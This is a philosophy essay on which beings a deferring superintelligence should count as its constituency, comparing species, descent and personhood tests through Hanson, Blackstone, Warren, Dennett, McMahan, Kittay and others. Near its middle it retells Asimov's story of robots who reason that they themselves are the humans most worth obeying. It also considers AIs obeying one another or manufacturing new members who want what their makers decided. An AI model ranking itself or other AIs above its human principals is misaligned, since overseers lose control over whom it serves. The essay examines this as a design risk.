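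The economist Robin Hanson goes further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), arguing that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own and their descendants' behavior, and he thinks that for at least ten thousand years most of those parts have been in culture instead of DNA. Developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as friendship, laughter and respect for law, and those systems will tend to pass them on to the systems they help to build. By his definition, Hanson argues, AIs therefore carry human genes forward, and people who fear them because they are strange are making an evolutionary mistake. Hanson's *AI Is Like Our Descendants* (2024) also starts from inheritance through both DNA and culture, but its title uses the weaker "like".

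The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) replies that Hanson has confused separate lines of inheritance. A human body carries several, each with its own generations, and natural selection doesn't favor all of them together. By Hanson's classification, the gut bacteria that people excrete would count as their descendants. The post describes people's resistance to being replaced by machines as "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage". A reader once similarly asked Hanson whether super-intelligent llamas would be our descendants if humans engineered them and looked after them.

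The reply seems right about the ordinary meaning of "descendant". Cultural inheritance is also a strange basis for deciding whom a superintelligence should defer to. It would make everyone who has learned from Aristotle his descendant, and it would give the weakest claim to people who can absorb little culture because of a disability. Hanson was arguing about whether people should fear and restrict AI. Even if AIs are descendants in his sense, he would need a further argument to show that a superintelligence should follow their choices.

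Letting training on members' writing satisfy the joining condition would also create a practical problem. A company can copy an AI system much faster than people can have and raise children, so whoever owned the most computers could add millions of members to the constituency and outvote everyone else.

To exclude AI systems, a rule could require each member to be a whole organism that developed from a living cell, and require that cell, or the egg and sperm that formed it, to have come from a member's body. This includes gene-edited children, clones and children from laboratory-grown eggs and sperm. Requiring a whole organism excludes cultured tumour cells, and requiring a cell excludes machines. The rule also excludes anyone whose first cell was entirely manufactured. It would exclude a computer copy of a person's mind too, unless copying a mind is a kind of birth. Some people seem to think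 it is. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) reports that a host at a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would have to think about biological reproduction, because people could upload their minds instead.

The requirement that a parent contribute a cell is clear, but it needs a defence. If the builders adopted it only to keep machines from having a say, they should argue for that exclusion directly. A better defence is that "parent" has always meant someone who contributes a cell, although until recently nobody had reason to imagine an alternative.

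### Human shape in English law

Another way to exclude machines is to require a human body. Spaemann comes close to this when he says that people must treat as "someone" anything that human beings have conceived and that "develops autonomously into an adult human form". English law once combined descent with bodily form in a similar way, as Sharpe (2007) recounts in *Foucault's Monsters, the Abnormal Individual and the Challenge of English Law*.

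In the thirteenth century the jurist Bracton wrote that a woman's "monster" did not count among her children, while a child with six fingers or a crooked back did. Britton, a little later, excluded children with three hands or feet. In 1590 Henry Swinburne added creatures with the head of a dog or a raven, reasoning that the law did not presume a human soul in so strange a shape. In the most famous version, from the middle of the eighteenth century, William Blackstone wrote that a "monster" that lacked human shape and resembled an animal in any part had no "inheritable blood" and could not inherit land, even if its mother was married. A deformed child with a human shape could inherit.

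On its face, this rule requires both human parents and a human shape. But Sharpe points out that these writers generally assumed monstrous births came from sex between women and animals, so they may have been requiring only two human parents and using the child's body as evidence about the father. Humans can't conceive with dogs or ravens, so that evidence was worthless, and any child the rule excluded had two human parents.

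Publishers reprinted the passage in more than twenty editions of Blackstone's *Commentaries* after his death, so it still circulated in the nineteenth century. In 2000, English judges had to decide whether surgeons could separate the conjoined twins known as Jodie and Mary. They rejected the suggestion that the twins were a monster in law and said the concept was no longer part of English law.

"Blood", in Blackstone's sense, depended on law as well as ancestry. He describes children born to unmarried parents as the sons of nobody, with no inheritable blood, although everyone might know who their mothers were. A rule based on descent needs somebody to decide which parents count, and for centuries English lawyers decided this with property and marriage in mind. The builders of a superintelligence would have different motives, but they could also define descent to suit themselves.

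### Whether ancestry is arbitrary

Savulescu's complaint that species membership is arbitrary seems to apply to descent as well, since nobody chooses their parents. Defenders of the descent test usually answer that ancestry already matters in families. Parents may feed their own children first, and few people call this discrimination.

The bioethicist Baruch Brody used a version of this answer to defend research on animals. He compared favoring one's own species to favoring one's family, nation or generation. *The Discounting Defense of Animal Research* (2015) argues that none of the usual justifications for favoring those groups extends to species. It adds that, because research has long harmed animals, these justifications may even support favoring other species in some ways.

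Scanlon's argument is stronger than Brody's because it doesn't rely on an analogy. Every human with profound disabilities really is somebody's child. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter is profoundly disabled, makes this fact central to her ethics. Strangers may have no tie to the daughter, but they owe something to her mother, which gives them a reason to recognize the daughter too. The argument is weaker for a child whose parents are dead or never cared about her, though Scanlon's defenders would probably say that the tie holds regardless of how anyone feels about it.

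But this argument only gives reasons to include people. A woman with a manufactured genome might have a husband, friends and adopted children, all of whom are members and care about her. If ties to members give strangers a reason to include a disabled daughter, they seem to give those strangers a reason to include this woman too. A defender of the descent test could answer that nobody can break or fake the tie of birth, whereas people can break or fake friendships. That is a sensible reason for a rule to use birth, since no illness, injury or hostile government can change the fact that someone had human parents, but it doesn't show that the woman deserves less.

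### Bloodlines and race

Governments have often used ancestry to exclude people. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 defined a white person as someone with only white ancestry, with a narrow exception for remote Native American ancestry. A German decree of 1935 classified anyone with three or more Jewish grandparents as a Jew, and so denied them citizenship. Singer's parallel between racism and speciesism, which Ross (2020) quotes, is a more serious problem for a descent test than for a species test, because a descent test also classifies by ancestry, as the racial laws did.

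The main reply is that the harm in those laws came from the founding set, the people from whom status was inherited. Even the German decree couldn't define Jewishness by descent alone. It counted a grandparent as Jewish if they had belonged to a Jewish religious community, then passed the label down. If the founding set is everyone alive, it excludes no race, and inheritance by descent passes membership to everyone's children. Blackstone defined blood relations as people who share an ancestor, and concluded from the biblical story of a first couple that all people are related to some degree. Evolutionary biology supports a similar conclusion.

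This reply works for everyone now alive, but not for future people without human parents. If two people with manufactured genomes had children in the ordinary way, their children and grandchildren would remain outsiders purely because of their ancestry, forming a hereditary caste. The one-parent rule softens this, since the child of an outsider and a member would be a member. The stricter rule makes it worse, because one manufactured ancestor would exclude every later descendant, just as one black ancestor could under Virginia's law.

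Members could avoid this by admitting outsiders, as countries do with immigrants, but much would depend on the terms. Under old English law, if the king made a foreigner a subject by letters patent, his sons could inherit his land only if they were born afterwards. If an act of Parliament naturalized him, sons born earlier could inherit too. Members who admitted a woman with a manufactured genome would have to decide whether her admission also covered her grown children.

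## Personhood as the test

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, retells a story about an old parrot in Brazil. When Prince Maurice, the Dutch governor, sent for the bird, it supposedly remarked on how many white men were in the room, guessed that the prince was "some General or other", and explained that it belonged to a Portuguese owner and looked after his chickens. Locke's argument doesn't need the story to be true. He thinks it obvious that if such birds had always talked like this, people would call them very intelligent parrots. And they would call a creature with a human body a man, even if it had no more reason all its life than a cat.

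Locke concludes that "man" means an animal with a certain bodily form, while "person" means "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same being at different times and places. By these definitions, the talking parrots could be persons even though they are not men, and the creature without reason would be a man but not a person. Species and descent are facts about what Locke calls a man. The personhood test uses his definition of a person, so it would include the woman with a manufactured genome regardless of where her cells came from.

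### Lists of capacities

Two of the best-known modern accounts come from arguments about abortion, where philosophers had to say what gives a being a right to life. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) uses "person" as a purely moral word for a being with a serious right to life. He argues that a being has this right only if it has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences. He suggests that rights depend on what their holders want. If a man asks a friend to destroy something he owns, the friend doesn't violate his right to it by doing so. A being with no idea of its own future can't want one, so on this view it has no right to life.

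Tooley thinks it is seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour, but not seriously wrong to kill it. So on his view, different rights require different capacities. He was writing about killing, but by the same reasoning a right to a say in humanity's future would belong only to beings who could want such a say. This condition is much harder to meet than being able to want to stay alive.

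Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, starts from an ambiguity in the word "human". In the genetic sense it means a member of the species, and in the moral sense it means a full member of the moral community. She thinks opponents of abortion slide from one sense to the other. To separate them, she imagines a space traveler who meets utterly unfamiliar beings and has to decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. Religion, art and tools would be good evidence that they are people, but their absence would prove little, because people might have outgrown such things or never developed them. She suggests that the traveler look for five traits:

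- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
- reasoning, meaning a developed capacity to solve new and relatively complex problems
- self-motivated activity, relatively independent of genes and of direct outside control
- the capacity to communicate about indefinitely many topics
- a concept of oneself, as an individual or as one of a kind

Warren doesn't think a being needs all five traits to be a person. She thinks consciousness and reasoning may well be enough, and that a being with none of the traits is certainly not a person.

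Singer relies mainly on the last of these traits. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) separates self-aware beings, who can want to finish their studies or have children, from merely conscious ones, whose wants are more immediate. A merely conscious animal falls asleep expecting nothing of the next day and wakes with no awareness of having existed before. Singer thinks death thwarts a self-aware being's plans, and that the birth of another being can't make up for this.

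In *Conditions of Personhood*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes six conditions for being a person, most of which build on earlier ones. A person is rational, has mental states, and is something whose behavior others can usefully explain by its beliefs and desires. Dennett treats these three together, and they are very easy to meet. Loggers in Maine say a young spruce "wants to spread his limbs", and since this helps them predict how it will grow, even a tree meets the conditions to a tiny degree. The other three are stricter. A person can also attribute beliefs and desires to others, can use language, and is conscious in some special way that philosophers often identify with self-consciousness. Dennett finds it hard to say whether all six together are enough.

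### What deference requires

These philosophers were mostly asking whom it is wrong to kill, or who is accountable for their actions. A superintelligence that defers to others faces a narrower question, and may not need every capacity on the longest of these lists. The relevant ones seem to be having a will, understanding a choice, and holding a view about how the world should go.

A will, as used here, is a fairly stable set of wants that guides what a being does. An AI can't defer to a being without a will, however much that being's welfare matters. The wants probably also have to reach beyond the present moment. If an animal wants food now, an AI can feed it out of kindness, but that doesn't give the animal any influence over the next century, about which it has no wishes.

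Understanding a choice means knowing what the options are and roughly what would follow from each. This understanding matters a great deal if the AI follows people's actual decisions, because a vote from someone who misunderstood the ballot is poor evidence of what they want. It matters less under CEV, which is based on what people would want if they knew more, such as which box holds the diamond Fred wants.

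The capacity to hold a view about how the world should go seems relevant because the constituency would decide matters far outside any member's own life. But many adults have hardly any such view and want to be left in peace with their families and work, and few people think they should lose the vote for that. A superintelligence could follow their wishes about their own lives and give these adults no weight on questions they don't care about.

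So a being needs a will to count on every version of deference, but needs understanding only on some. Most of the stricter conditions are unnecessary. Dennett's language condition is too demanding, because someone who has lost the power of speech still wants things, although language makes those wants easier to discover. Accountability is also unnecessary, since voters don't have to answer for how they vote. Another of Dennett's conditions, having wants about one's own wants, is useful but not required. CEV is supposed to move people closer to who they wish they were. That step relies on such wants, like Fred's hope to outgrow his hatred, and would change nothing for a being without them.

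Even this fairly low requirement excludes some humans with profound cognitive disability, and it is hard to apply to infants. Defenders of the test accept these problems more readily than its critics do.

### The case for following wills

Defenders of this test can argue that deferring means following someone's will, and a chromosome or a family tree has no will. If a superintelligence follows some wills and ignores others, the choice should depend on something that makes a will worth heeding, such as that its owner has plans and can care how things turn out. Dennett says a person's dignity "does not depend on one's parentage" or even on having been born, which is almost the opposite of Spaemann's view.

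The case of the woman with a manufactured genome shows why personhood is an attractive test. Suppose she has voted in every election for thirty years before anyone sequences her DNA. Her neighbors would then learn something about her cells, but nothing about her reasons for voting as she did. If those reasons deserved consideration before the discovery, it is hard to see why they wouldn't afterward.

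Yudkowsky's thought experiment about terrorists also supports the test, perhaps more than he intended. He wanted programmers to follow a rule that they would be content to see their enemies follow. If a civilization on another planet built the first superintelligence, and it were eventually going to reach Earth, humans would hope that its builders hadn't limited the constituency to their own species or descendants. Humans would want a rule that included anyone with plans and a point of view, so it seems inconsistent for them to refuse to adopt that rule themselves.

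The personhood test is also simpler in some ways. The species test needs an extra clause to exclude cultured tumor cells and donated kidneys, and the descent test needs a founding set. The personhood test excludes cells and kidneys without an extra clause because they have no wants. For the same reason, it excludes embryos and anyone who has permanently lost consciousness.

Furlan (2022), in *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, argues that personhood is less obviously central to full moral rights than Warren assumes. The objection is a serious problem for Warren's argument about abortion, but less serious for a rule about deference, which concerns political agency and leaves open whose interests count.

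### One line or a sliding scale

Reasoning, foresight and self-awareness come in degrees. A rule based on them can either set a threshold, giving an equal say to everyone who meets it and none to anyone else, or use a scale, giving more say to those who have more of these capacities.

Suppose three people score 10, 20 and 30 on some measure of the capacity, and the threshold is 5. If everyone above the threshold counts equally, each has a third of the influence. If weight is proportional to score, they have a sixth, a third and a half. A newcomer who scored 600 would then have ten times as much influence as the other three combined, which is one reason proportional weighting is so worrying when some people could be radically enhanced.

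The American philosopher John Rawls offers a way to base equality on a quality that people have to different degrees. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he notes that some points inside a circle are closer to its center than others, but all of them are equally inside it. He calls being inside the circle a "range property". He thinks the range property that matters for justice is having at least a minimum capacity to form a conception of one's own good and to have a sense of justice. A brilliant judge and a less intelligent clerk both have it, so they have an equal claim to justice.

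If reasoning helps to make a will worth heeding, better reasoning should presumably make it more worth heeding, so it isn't obvious why only being above the line should matter. This is a good objection when people are choosing a judge or a surgeon. It is weaker here, because a superintelligence already reasons better than every member of humanity and wouldn't consult them for their expertise. They contribute a will of their own, and the dim clerk has one as much as the judge does. This also suggests that the line should be low.

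Warren thinks that every person has full and equal moral rights, and that any other being has a stronger right to life the more it resembles a person. She puts a late fetus about level with a newborn guppy, and says that killing a newborn baby or a chimpanzee requires a very strong justification because both are so close to being persons. A constituency could work in a similar way, with an equal vote for every person and more protection for other beings the closer they come to personhood.

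No version of the personhood test draws a sharp line. A child acquires foresight gradually, and nobody could name the day on which it was enough. Tooley thinks worries about arbitrary cut-off points fade once people have settled the moral principle. That seems too optimistic, because a principle can establish what the line should depend on and still leave thousands of people near it. Governments face the same difficulty with voting and set a minimum age, which is crude but avoids having to test each person.

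### Machines that would qualify

Warren wrote in 1973 that citizens of the next century should be prepared to recognize advanced, self-aware robots or computers as "people in the fullest sense". This follows from her view that being genetically human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. A superintelligence using her test would defer to humanity only in the moral sense of "human". An AI system that passed the test would belong on the same terms as everyone else, and if the test sets a threshold, its vote would count as much as any human's.

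Whether a particular machine passes depends heavily on what counts as wanting something. Tooley describes a machine that searches for an electrical outlet when its batteries run low. On a purely behavioral definition, it wants to recharge. Tooley rejects that definition because he thinks it is a conceptual truth that things without consciousness can't have rights, and he restricts rights to subjects of experience. Dennett, by contrast, says the only good strategy against a strong chess computer is to treat it as having beliefs and desires. He sees no useful way to separate systems that "really" have them from those that don't, except by adding stricter conditions from later in his list. A machine with elaborate long-term plans but no consciousness would fail Tooley's condition, while on Dennett's approach the result would depend on what else the machine could do.

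The most direct forecasts about conscious machines come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 specialists in AI research or policy; 7 professional forecasters; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which includes simulated brains as well as AI systems. They told participants to consider only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

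The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The median chance that someone would have created one by the end of the century was 65%, and 2050 was the date by which it reached 50%. For earlier dates the estimates were lower: 40% for 2040, 20% for 2030 and only 4.5% for 2025. Most participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence. They considered simulated brains the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.

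Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, because they recruited partly through their own contacts and research groups on the subject. They point to a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and the US public both gave a median of 2050 for the year by which conscious AI is as likely as not. The two surveys agree on that date, so the bias may not have distorted the timing much. Respondents to both surveys were guessing, though, about a question that has no settled theory.

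For AI systems that already exist, the closest estimate is the 4.5% for 2025. The typical participant thought it very unlikely, but not absurd, that a system with experiences would exist by then. Developers have released much more capable systems since. The estimate also covers only experience, which is one of several capacities on these lists. A digital mind might feel pain without having plans, or have plans without feeling anything.

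Present systems do rather well on some of Warren's other traits. Large language models can discuss almost any topic and solve many problems that are new to them. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, but usually because somebody asked, so it is debatable whether this counts as self-motivated activity. It is much less clear whether any of these systems has a concept of itself or only uses the word "I" fluently. Language models learned to write from text by people who often mention their own wishes, so they would probably talk about wishes whether or not they had any. Caviola and Saad note that Anthropic has started to assess the welfare of its models, which shows that a developer takes the possibility seriously but is weak evidence about the models themselves.

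Dennett uses a story about a dog to show how little we can conclude from behavior. Her owner was sitting in the only chair she was allowed to sleep in. She whimpered, went to the front door and scratched at it, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe something false, which would show that she thought of him as having beliefs. But she may only have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door. Dennett suggests looking for deception that is too novel to be a habit. That is probably good advice, but it would be strange to give machines a share in humanity's decisions because they were good at deceiving.

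### Making new members

Machines that qualified as persons could soon be numerous. Participants in the 2025 survey were told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Most doubted that individual minds with enormous capacities would contribute much to the total, so they were presumably imagining many minds closer to human scale. If a billion such minds each had a vote, they would make up roughly a ninth of an electorate that also included today's eight billion people.

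Unlike the descent test, the personhood test can't exclude such machines, because they would genuinely meet it. Their makers, who might include the superintelligence, could also make them sincerely want whatever the makers had already decided to do.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a related objection to Singer. He asked why newly created preferences can't outweigh someone's desire to live if the preferences of others can. Singer answers that satisfying an existing preference is good, but creating a preference in order to satisfy it is usually pointless. People don't make themselves thirsty just because they have plenty of water. Warren reaches a similar conclusion with a story in which alien scientists plan to turn a captured explorer's cells into hundreds of thousands of new people. She thinks he is entitled to escape, even if he would lose only a day of freedom by staying, because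 the rights of actual people outweigh those of potential people.

These arguments show that nobody has a duty to create new members, and that the wishes of members who don't exist yet can't override those of members who do. They don't help once the new members exist, and by Warren's own account the explorer's copies would be people as soon as the scientists had made them. A personhood test used as a standing rule would therefore need a separate rule, settled before anyone starts creating persons, about who may create them and how many.

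### Who sets the examination

Tests of capacity have a bad record in politics. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required would-be voters to read a section of the state constitution, understand it when it was read aloud, or give a reasonable interpretation of it. Officials chose the section and judged the answer, and they used this discretion to turn away Black applicants. Several southern states exempted men from these tests if their fathers or grandfathers had been entitled to vote before 1867, when hardly any Black men in the South could. This descent test let white men vote even if they would have failed the capacity test. The Supreme Court rejected such exemptions in 1915, but literacy tests survived until Congress suspended them across much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationwide.

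Defenders of the personhood test could reply that literacy was the wrong capacity to test, since people who can't read have wills and opinions like anyone else's. That is true, and a low threshold would let officials exclude fewer people. But the states that imposed literacy tests had also spent far less on schools for Black children, so the tests partly measured harm those states had caused. Dennett's conditions for personhood raise a similar worry, because he thinks being a person depends partly on being treated as one. If he is right, people or machines whom everyone treated as objects might fail a personhood test partly because of that treatment.

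A better reply is to presume that all humans qualify, without examining them. This would prevent most of the abuse, but the presumption would have to rest on species or birth, so personhood would no longer be the only test. Machines, unlike humans, would still have to prove that they were persons.

A superintelligence that decided who counts as a person would also be deciding whom it had to obey. Isaac Asimov's story "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) is about this problem. His robots have to obey human beings, and their manufacturer wants to introduce them on Earth, where the person giving the orders might be a child, a fool or a criminal. It therefore builds George Ten, a robot that can judge which humans to obey. George Ten discusses the question with an earlier model, George Nine. They decide that a being's mind, character and knowledge matter, and that bodily form and superficial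 traits such as age and skin color do not. They conclude that the fittest human beings they know are each other.

Neither robot malfunctions or breaks an instruction. They reach their conclusion because they judge who counts as human only by mental qualities, treat those qualities as a scale, and score very high on it themselves. Using a threshold instead of a scale would make the result less extreme, since George Ten would then be one qualified member among billions, unless he could copy himself. Builders could also rule that a system never counts as one of its own principals. That rule is easy to defend, because a system that follows its own choices isn't deferring to anyone. But it wouldn't stop George Nine and George Ten from obeying each other. To prevent that, builders would have to exclude all AI systems, including any that were persons.

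Builders might instead leave less for the AI to interpret. Tooley separates the moral question of which properties make something a person from the factual question of whether a given being has them, so builders could settle the moral question and leave only the facts to the AI. But the two questions are hard to keep separate. Warren admits that her five traits would be difficult to define precisely, and she assumes that her space traveler knows roughly what they mean. Each vague word, such as "reasoning" or "self-motivated", would leave a superintelligence some freedom to choose whom it defers to. It would be safer for people to apply the test, although they can also have an interest in the answer, as the officials in Mississippi did.

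## People with profound cognitive disability

*Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* estimates that roughly 1% to 3% of people have an intellectual disability, and that about one in fifty of those has a profound one. The figures are loose because clinicians have no agreed criteria. In a population of eight billion, they amount to between 1.6 and 4.8 million people with a profound disability. The species and descent tests include all of them, but the personhood test probably excludes those who have no desires about the future.

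Most people with intellectual disabilities have plans and opinions and would easily pass the personhood test. The dispute is about people who have no language and perhaps no wishes beyond the next few hours.

### The argument from marginal cases

Philosophers first took up profound disability mainly in order to argue about animals. Their argument, known as the argument from marginal cases, goes roughly like this:

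1. Most people believe that every human has a higher moral status than any animal.
2. When someone asks them why, they cite mental capacities such as self-consciousness or the ability to act for reasons.
3. Some humans have these capacities to no greater degree than some animals do.
4. If a capacity is what gives individuals their status, those who have it to the same degree have the same status.
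5. So either those humans rank no higher than those animals, or the animals rank as high as the humans, or mental capacity isn't what gives humans their status.

Infants and people with dementia are poor examples for step 3 because infants will probably develop self-consciousness and people with dementia once had it. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan therefore concentrates on people he calls "radically cognitively limited". They are conscious, but their capacities, and their potential from birth, are no higher than those of the most developed animals. He thinks nobody has answered the argument satisfactorily. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody proposes killing a radically cognitively limited person to save several others.

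With a small change, the argument also applies to the question of whom an AI should defer to. If an AI follows a woman's choices because she has a will, and a chimpanzee has a will of the same kind, the AI should follow the choices of both or neither. This version is less frightening than the original, because someone without a say can still have a right to life. But the people with a say might decide what that right amounts to.

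### McMahan and Kittay

McMahan thinks the explanation in step 2 is correct. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, he reports that he often asks students why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel outside the window. They always mention some mental capacity, and he can't recall any of them answering that they belong to the human species. These capacities also make possible some of the best things in human life, such as close friendship and difficult achievements. He doubts that a radically limited person's life could go as well as a modestly good ordinary one, even in the best surroundings imaginable.

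He concludes that people with purely physical disabilities have exactly the same status as anyone else, and that if radically limited people have that status too, it must be for some other reason. He suspects that belief in their equality is less deep than it seems. Many philosophers think society should give priority to whoever is worst off, yet he knows of none who asks others to make large sacrifices for radically limited people. This is weak evidence, because rich countries also do little for the poorest foreigners, and few of their citizens would say that those foreigners have lower moral status.

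McMahan knows that these arguments can hurt disabled people's families and might encourage worse treatment. One of his answers to people who ask why he raises them is that anyone who campaigns for radically limited people ought, for consistency, to stop eating animals. Another is that defenders of abortion often rely on the fetus's undeveloped mind, and can't easily do so if mental capacity doesn't affect who is inviolable.

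Eva Kittay, whose daughter is profoundly disabled, rejects step 3. She doubts that anyone can be certain that a given human has only the mental capacities of an animal, and says she doesn't know what such a comparison means. Some people with severe impairments clearly appreciate music, for example. McMahan answers that a fetus that has just become conscious, at around seven months, has less self-awareness, sociability and reasoning than an adult chimpanzee. A genetic defect or an injury could stop its brain from developing further while its body kept growing.

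McMahan's answer shows that such people could exist, but not how to identify them. Someone who can neither speak nor control her movements may understand much more than she can reveal. A superintelligence might do better than doctors, since CEV assumes that it can model a person's mind in detail. Kittay's doubt is therefore a strong objection to examinations by officials, but it would weaken if a machine could reliably tell what someone understands.

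Kittay's other objection would remain. She denies that moral standing depends only on what is inside an individual's head, and compares belonging to the human species with belonging to a family. She has also had to defend writing philosophy as a mother, and in *The personal is philosophical is political* (2009) she calls it continuous with the unseen work of caring for a disabled person. It would be strange to ignore what she knows, since hardly anyone else in the debate has spent decades with someone who has a profound cognitive disability. But people's convictions go further than family ties, since, as McMahan points out, most people also think society should pay to keep radically limited people alive even if they have no living relatives.

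*Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (2016) argues that McMahan and Kittay cannot reach their conclusions from their theories alone. McMahan's theory has trouble protecting infants with severe disabilities, and Kittay's has trouble protecting infants whose families don't support them. The article holds that both philosophers also rely on deep convictions about who belongs to the community of equals. Philosophers disagree about how much weight such convictions deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that some reject any attempt to make them immune from argument, and that Singer gives them no presumptive weight.

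### Repairing the personhood test

Several philosophers have tried to explain why people with profound cognitive disabilities count for more than animals do, without relying on species membership alone. Their proposals matter because a personhood test based on one of them might include everyone. Two imagined adults, Ben and Anna, help to compare the proposals. Lack of oxygen during birth badly damaged Ben's brain. Anna has lacked, since conception, some of the genes that direct brain growth. Both enjoy company and music, and neither has a concept of next week.

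Under Kagan's modal personism, Ben counts for more than an animal does, since he would have been a person if the birth had gone well. Anna's case is harder. In the 2016 essay, Kagan considers someone whose genes prevent personhood and who could not have existed with other genes. He is inclined to say that such a human would count no more than an animal with the same capacities, although he doubts that a small change in the genes would have produced somebody else. In his later book, *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), he leans further toward this doubt. According to Lloyd's *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* (2021), Kagan is inclined to reject the view that a person could not have existed with a different original genome, so Anna could have been a person if her genome had been slightly different.

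McMahan disagrees in *On 'Modal Personism'*. A person can survive losing her mental capacities, but he thinks it doesn't follow that the same person could have begun life without the genes for them. On his view, people are essentially minds, so an individual doesn't exist until its brain can support consciousness. Most people with severe impairments lost the physical basis for personhood before that point, so he concludes that they could never have been persons, whether the cause was genetic or not. McMahan (1996) had already argued that without the cause of a congenital impairment, a different individual would usually have been born instead.

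The American bioethicist David DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, thinks these questions of identity shouldn't matter. He imagines two infants who lack cerebral hemispheres, one because of an accident of development and the other because of genes that are essential to him. On Kagan's original view the first has a higher status than the second, which DeGrazia finds hard to believe. He also draws an analogy with missed field goals. Fans may feel worse when a kick hits the post than when it goes wide, but neither scores.

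Kagan's proposal also has a problem with dogs, because if gene therapy could gradually turn a dog into a person, every dog could have been one. He answers that this possibility is very remote, while Anna's is close. But then her standing would depend partly on the state of veterinary medicine. The proposal doesn't give Anna full equality either. In a review of Kagan's book, the philosopher Benjamin Elmore explains that Kagan would sort individuals into perhaps half a dozen levels of status, and that severely disabled humans would still count for less than typical adults.

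S. Matthew Liao's *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (2010) argues that anyone with the genetic basis for moral agency has rights, even if the agency never develops. Liao intends this to cover all human beings without favoring their species, since an alien with a similar basis would also qualify. Ben qualifies because a lack of oxygen did not change his genes. Anna qualifies only if her remaining genes still amount to a basis for agency. A defender could say that she has nearly all of the instructions and that the few missing ones merely block the rest, but then someone has to decide how many can be missing before she lacks the basis altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* calls this distinction conceptually difficult and morally uncertain.

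Grau objects to Liao's account that genes for moral agency are valuable only as a means to agency. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) replies that his account survives this and Grau's other objections. Grau's point seems particularly strong in Anna's case, because her genes for moral agency will never lead to it. Liao also accepts that a physical basis for moral agency needn't be genetic, which has the surprising consequence that a computer program that would reliably develop into a moral agent might have rights before anyone ran it.

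The bioethicist Russell DiSilvestro avoids counting genes by arguing that every human, including Anna, has the capacity to acquire the relevant capacities, if only through some future technology. He has to add that Anna would survive this technology, whereas a chimpanzee would be destroyed and replaced by a new being. His argument then depends on species being essential to an individual's identity, which is close to what it was supposed to avoid.

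In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold in a set of central capabilities, including health, friendship and political participation. She bases the list on the characteristic human form of life, which fits Elizabeth Anderson's remark about a child's right to learn language. On her view, neither the cause of an impairment nor what the child could have been matters, so Anna and Ben are in the same position. This is a considerable advantage over Kagan's and Liao's views.

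McMahan criticizes this sort of view, which he calls the Species Norm Account. He asks in what sense Anna fails to realize her own nature, since high mental capacities are only statistically typical of humans. If the answer is that humans are *supposed* to have them, the norm is a value judgement, not a biological fact. He also asks which humans set the norm, because the earliest members of the species may have had minds closer to those of other apes. If the norm changes with the species, people who died thousands of years ago become worse off whenever their descendants become cleverer. Adjusting the norm for age doesn't help much, because it implies that ordinary decline in old age is no misfortune.

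Nussbaum could accept that the norm is a value judgement, since hers is a theory of justice, not biology. Lloyd's example is harder to answer. Suppose gene editing splits humanity into two species that can't interbreed. By an improbable coincidence, every child in the next generation of one species is born with a severe cognitive impairment, while only a few in the other are. If the norm is whatever is typical, the impaired children of the first species would have a lower status than equally impaired children of the second.

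In *Person-Rearing Relationships as a Key to Higher Moral Status* (2014), Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum explain higher moral status through upbringing instead. A baby and a dog may have similar minds, but someone can raise the baby to be a person. When a father babbles back at his daughter and waits for her turn, her noises become the beginning of a conversation, while a dog's barking doesn't, whatever its owner says to it. On their view, the capacity to take part in this kind of upbringing has the same type of value as the sophisticated capacities of adults.

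This seems a good account of babies. For Anna, much depends on whether the parents' aim has to be achievable. If they can raise her as a person while knowing that she will never become one, a couple could presumably raise a chimpanzee the same way. If the aim has to be achievable, the account excludes Anna. Jaworska and Tannenbaum could say that what she does with her parents is still a fragment of human life in a way that the chimpanzee's behavior isn't, but this relies on her being human, which the account was meant to explain.

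Lloyd thinks theories that rank humans above animals face a dilemma. If they rely on individuals' actual capacities, they give some disabled people a lower status. If they rely on something further from the individual, such as what her species is like, it is hard to see why that matters so much. He concludes that all or almost all animals, including humans, have the same moral status. These arguments may show that Anna deserves as much respect as anyone else, but they don't give her a will that an AI could defer to, such as a view of the next century.

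### Humans and animals of equal capacity

Psychologists have studied the conviction that these theories try to explain. In six studies with 2,217 participants, published as *Humans First* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked people whether to prioritize humans or animals when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. Most participants put the humans first, both in studies that specified the capacities of particular individuals and in one that specified what was typical of the species.

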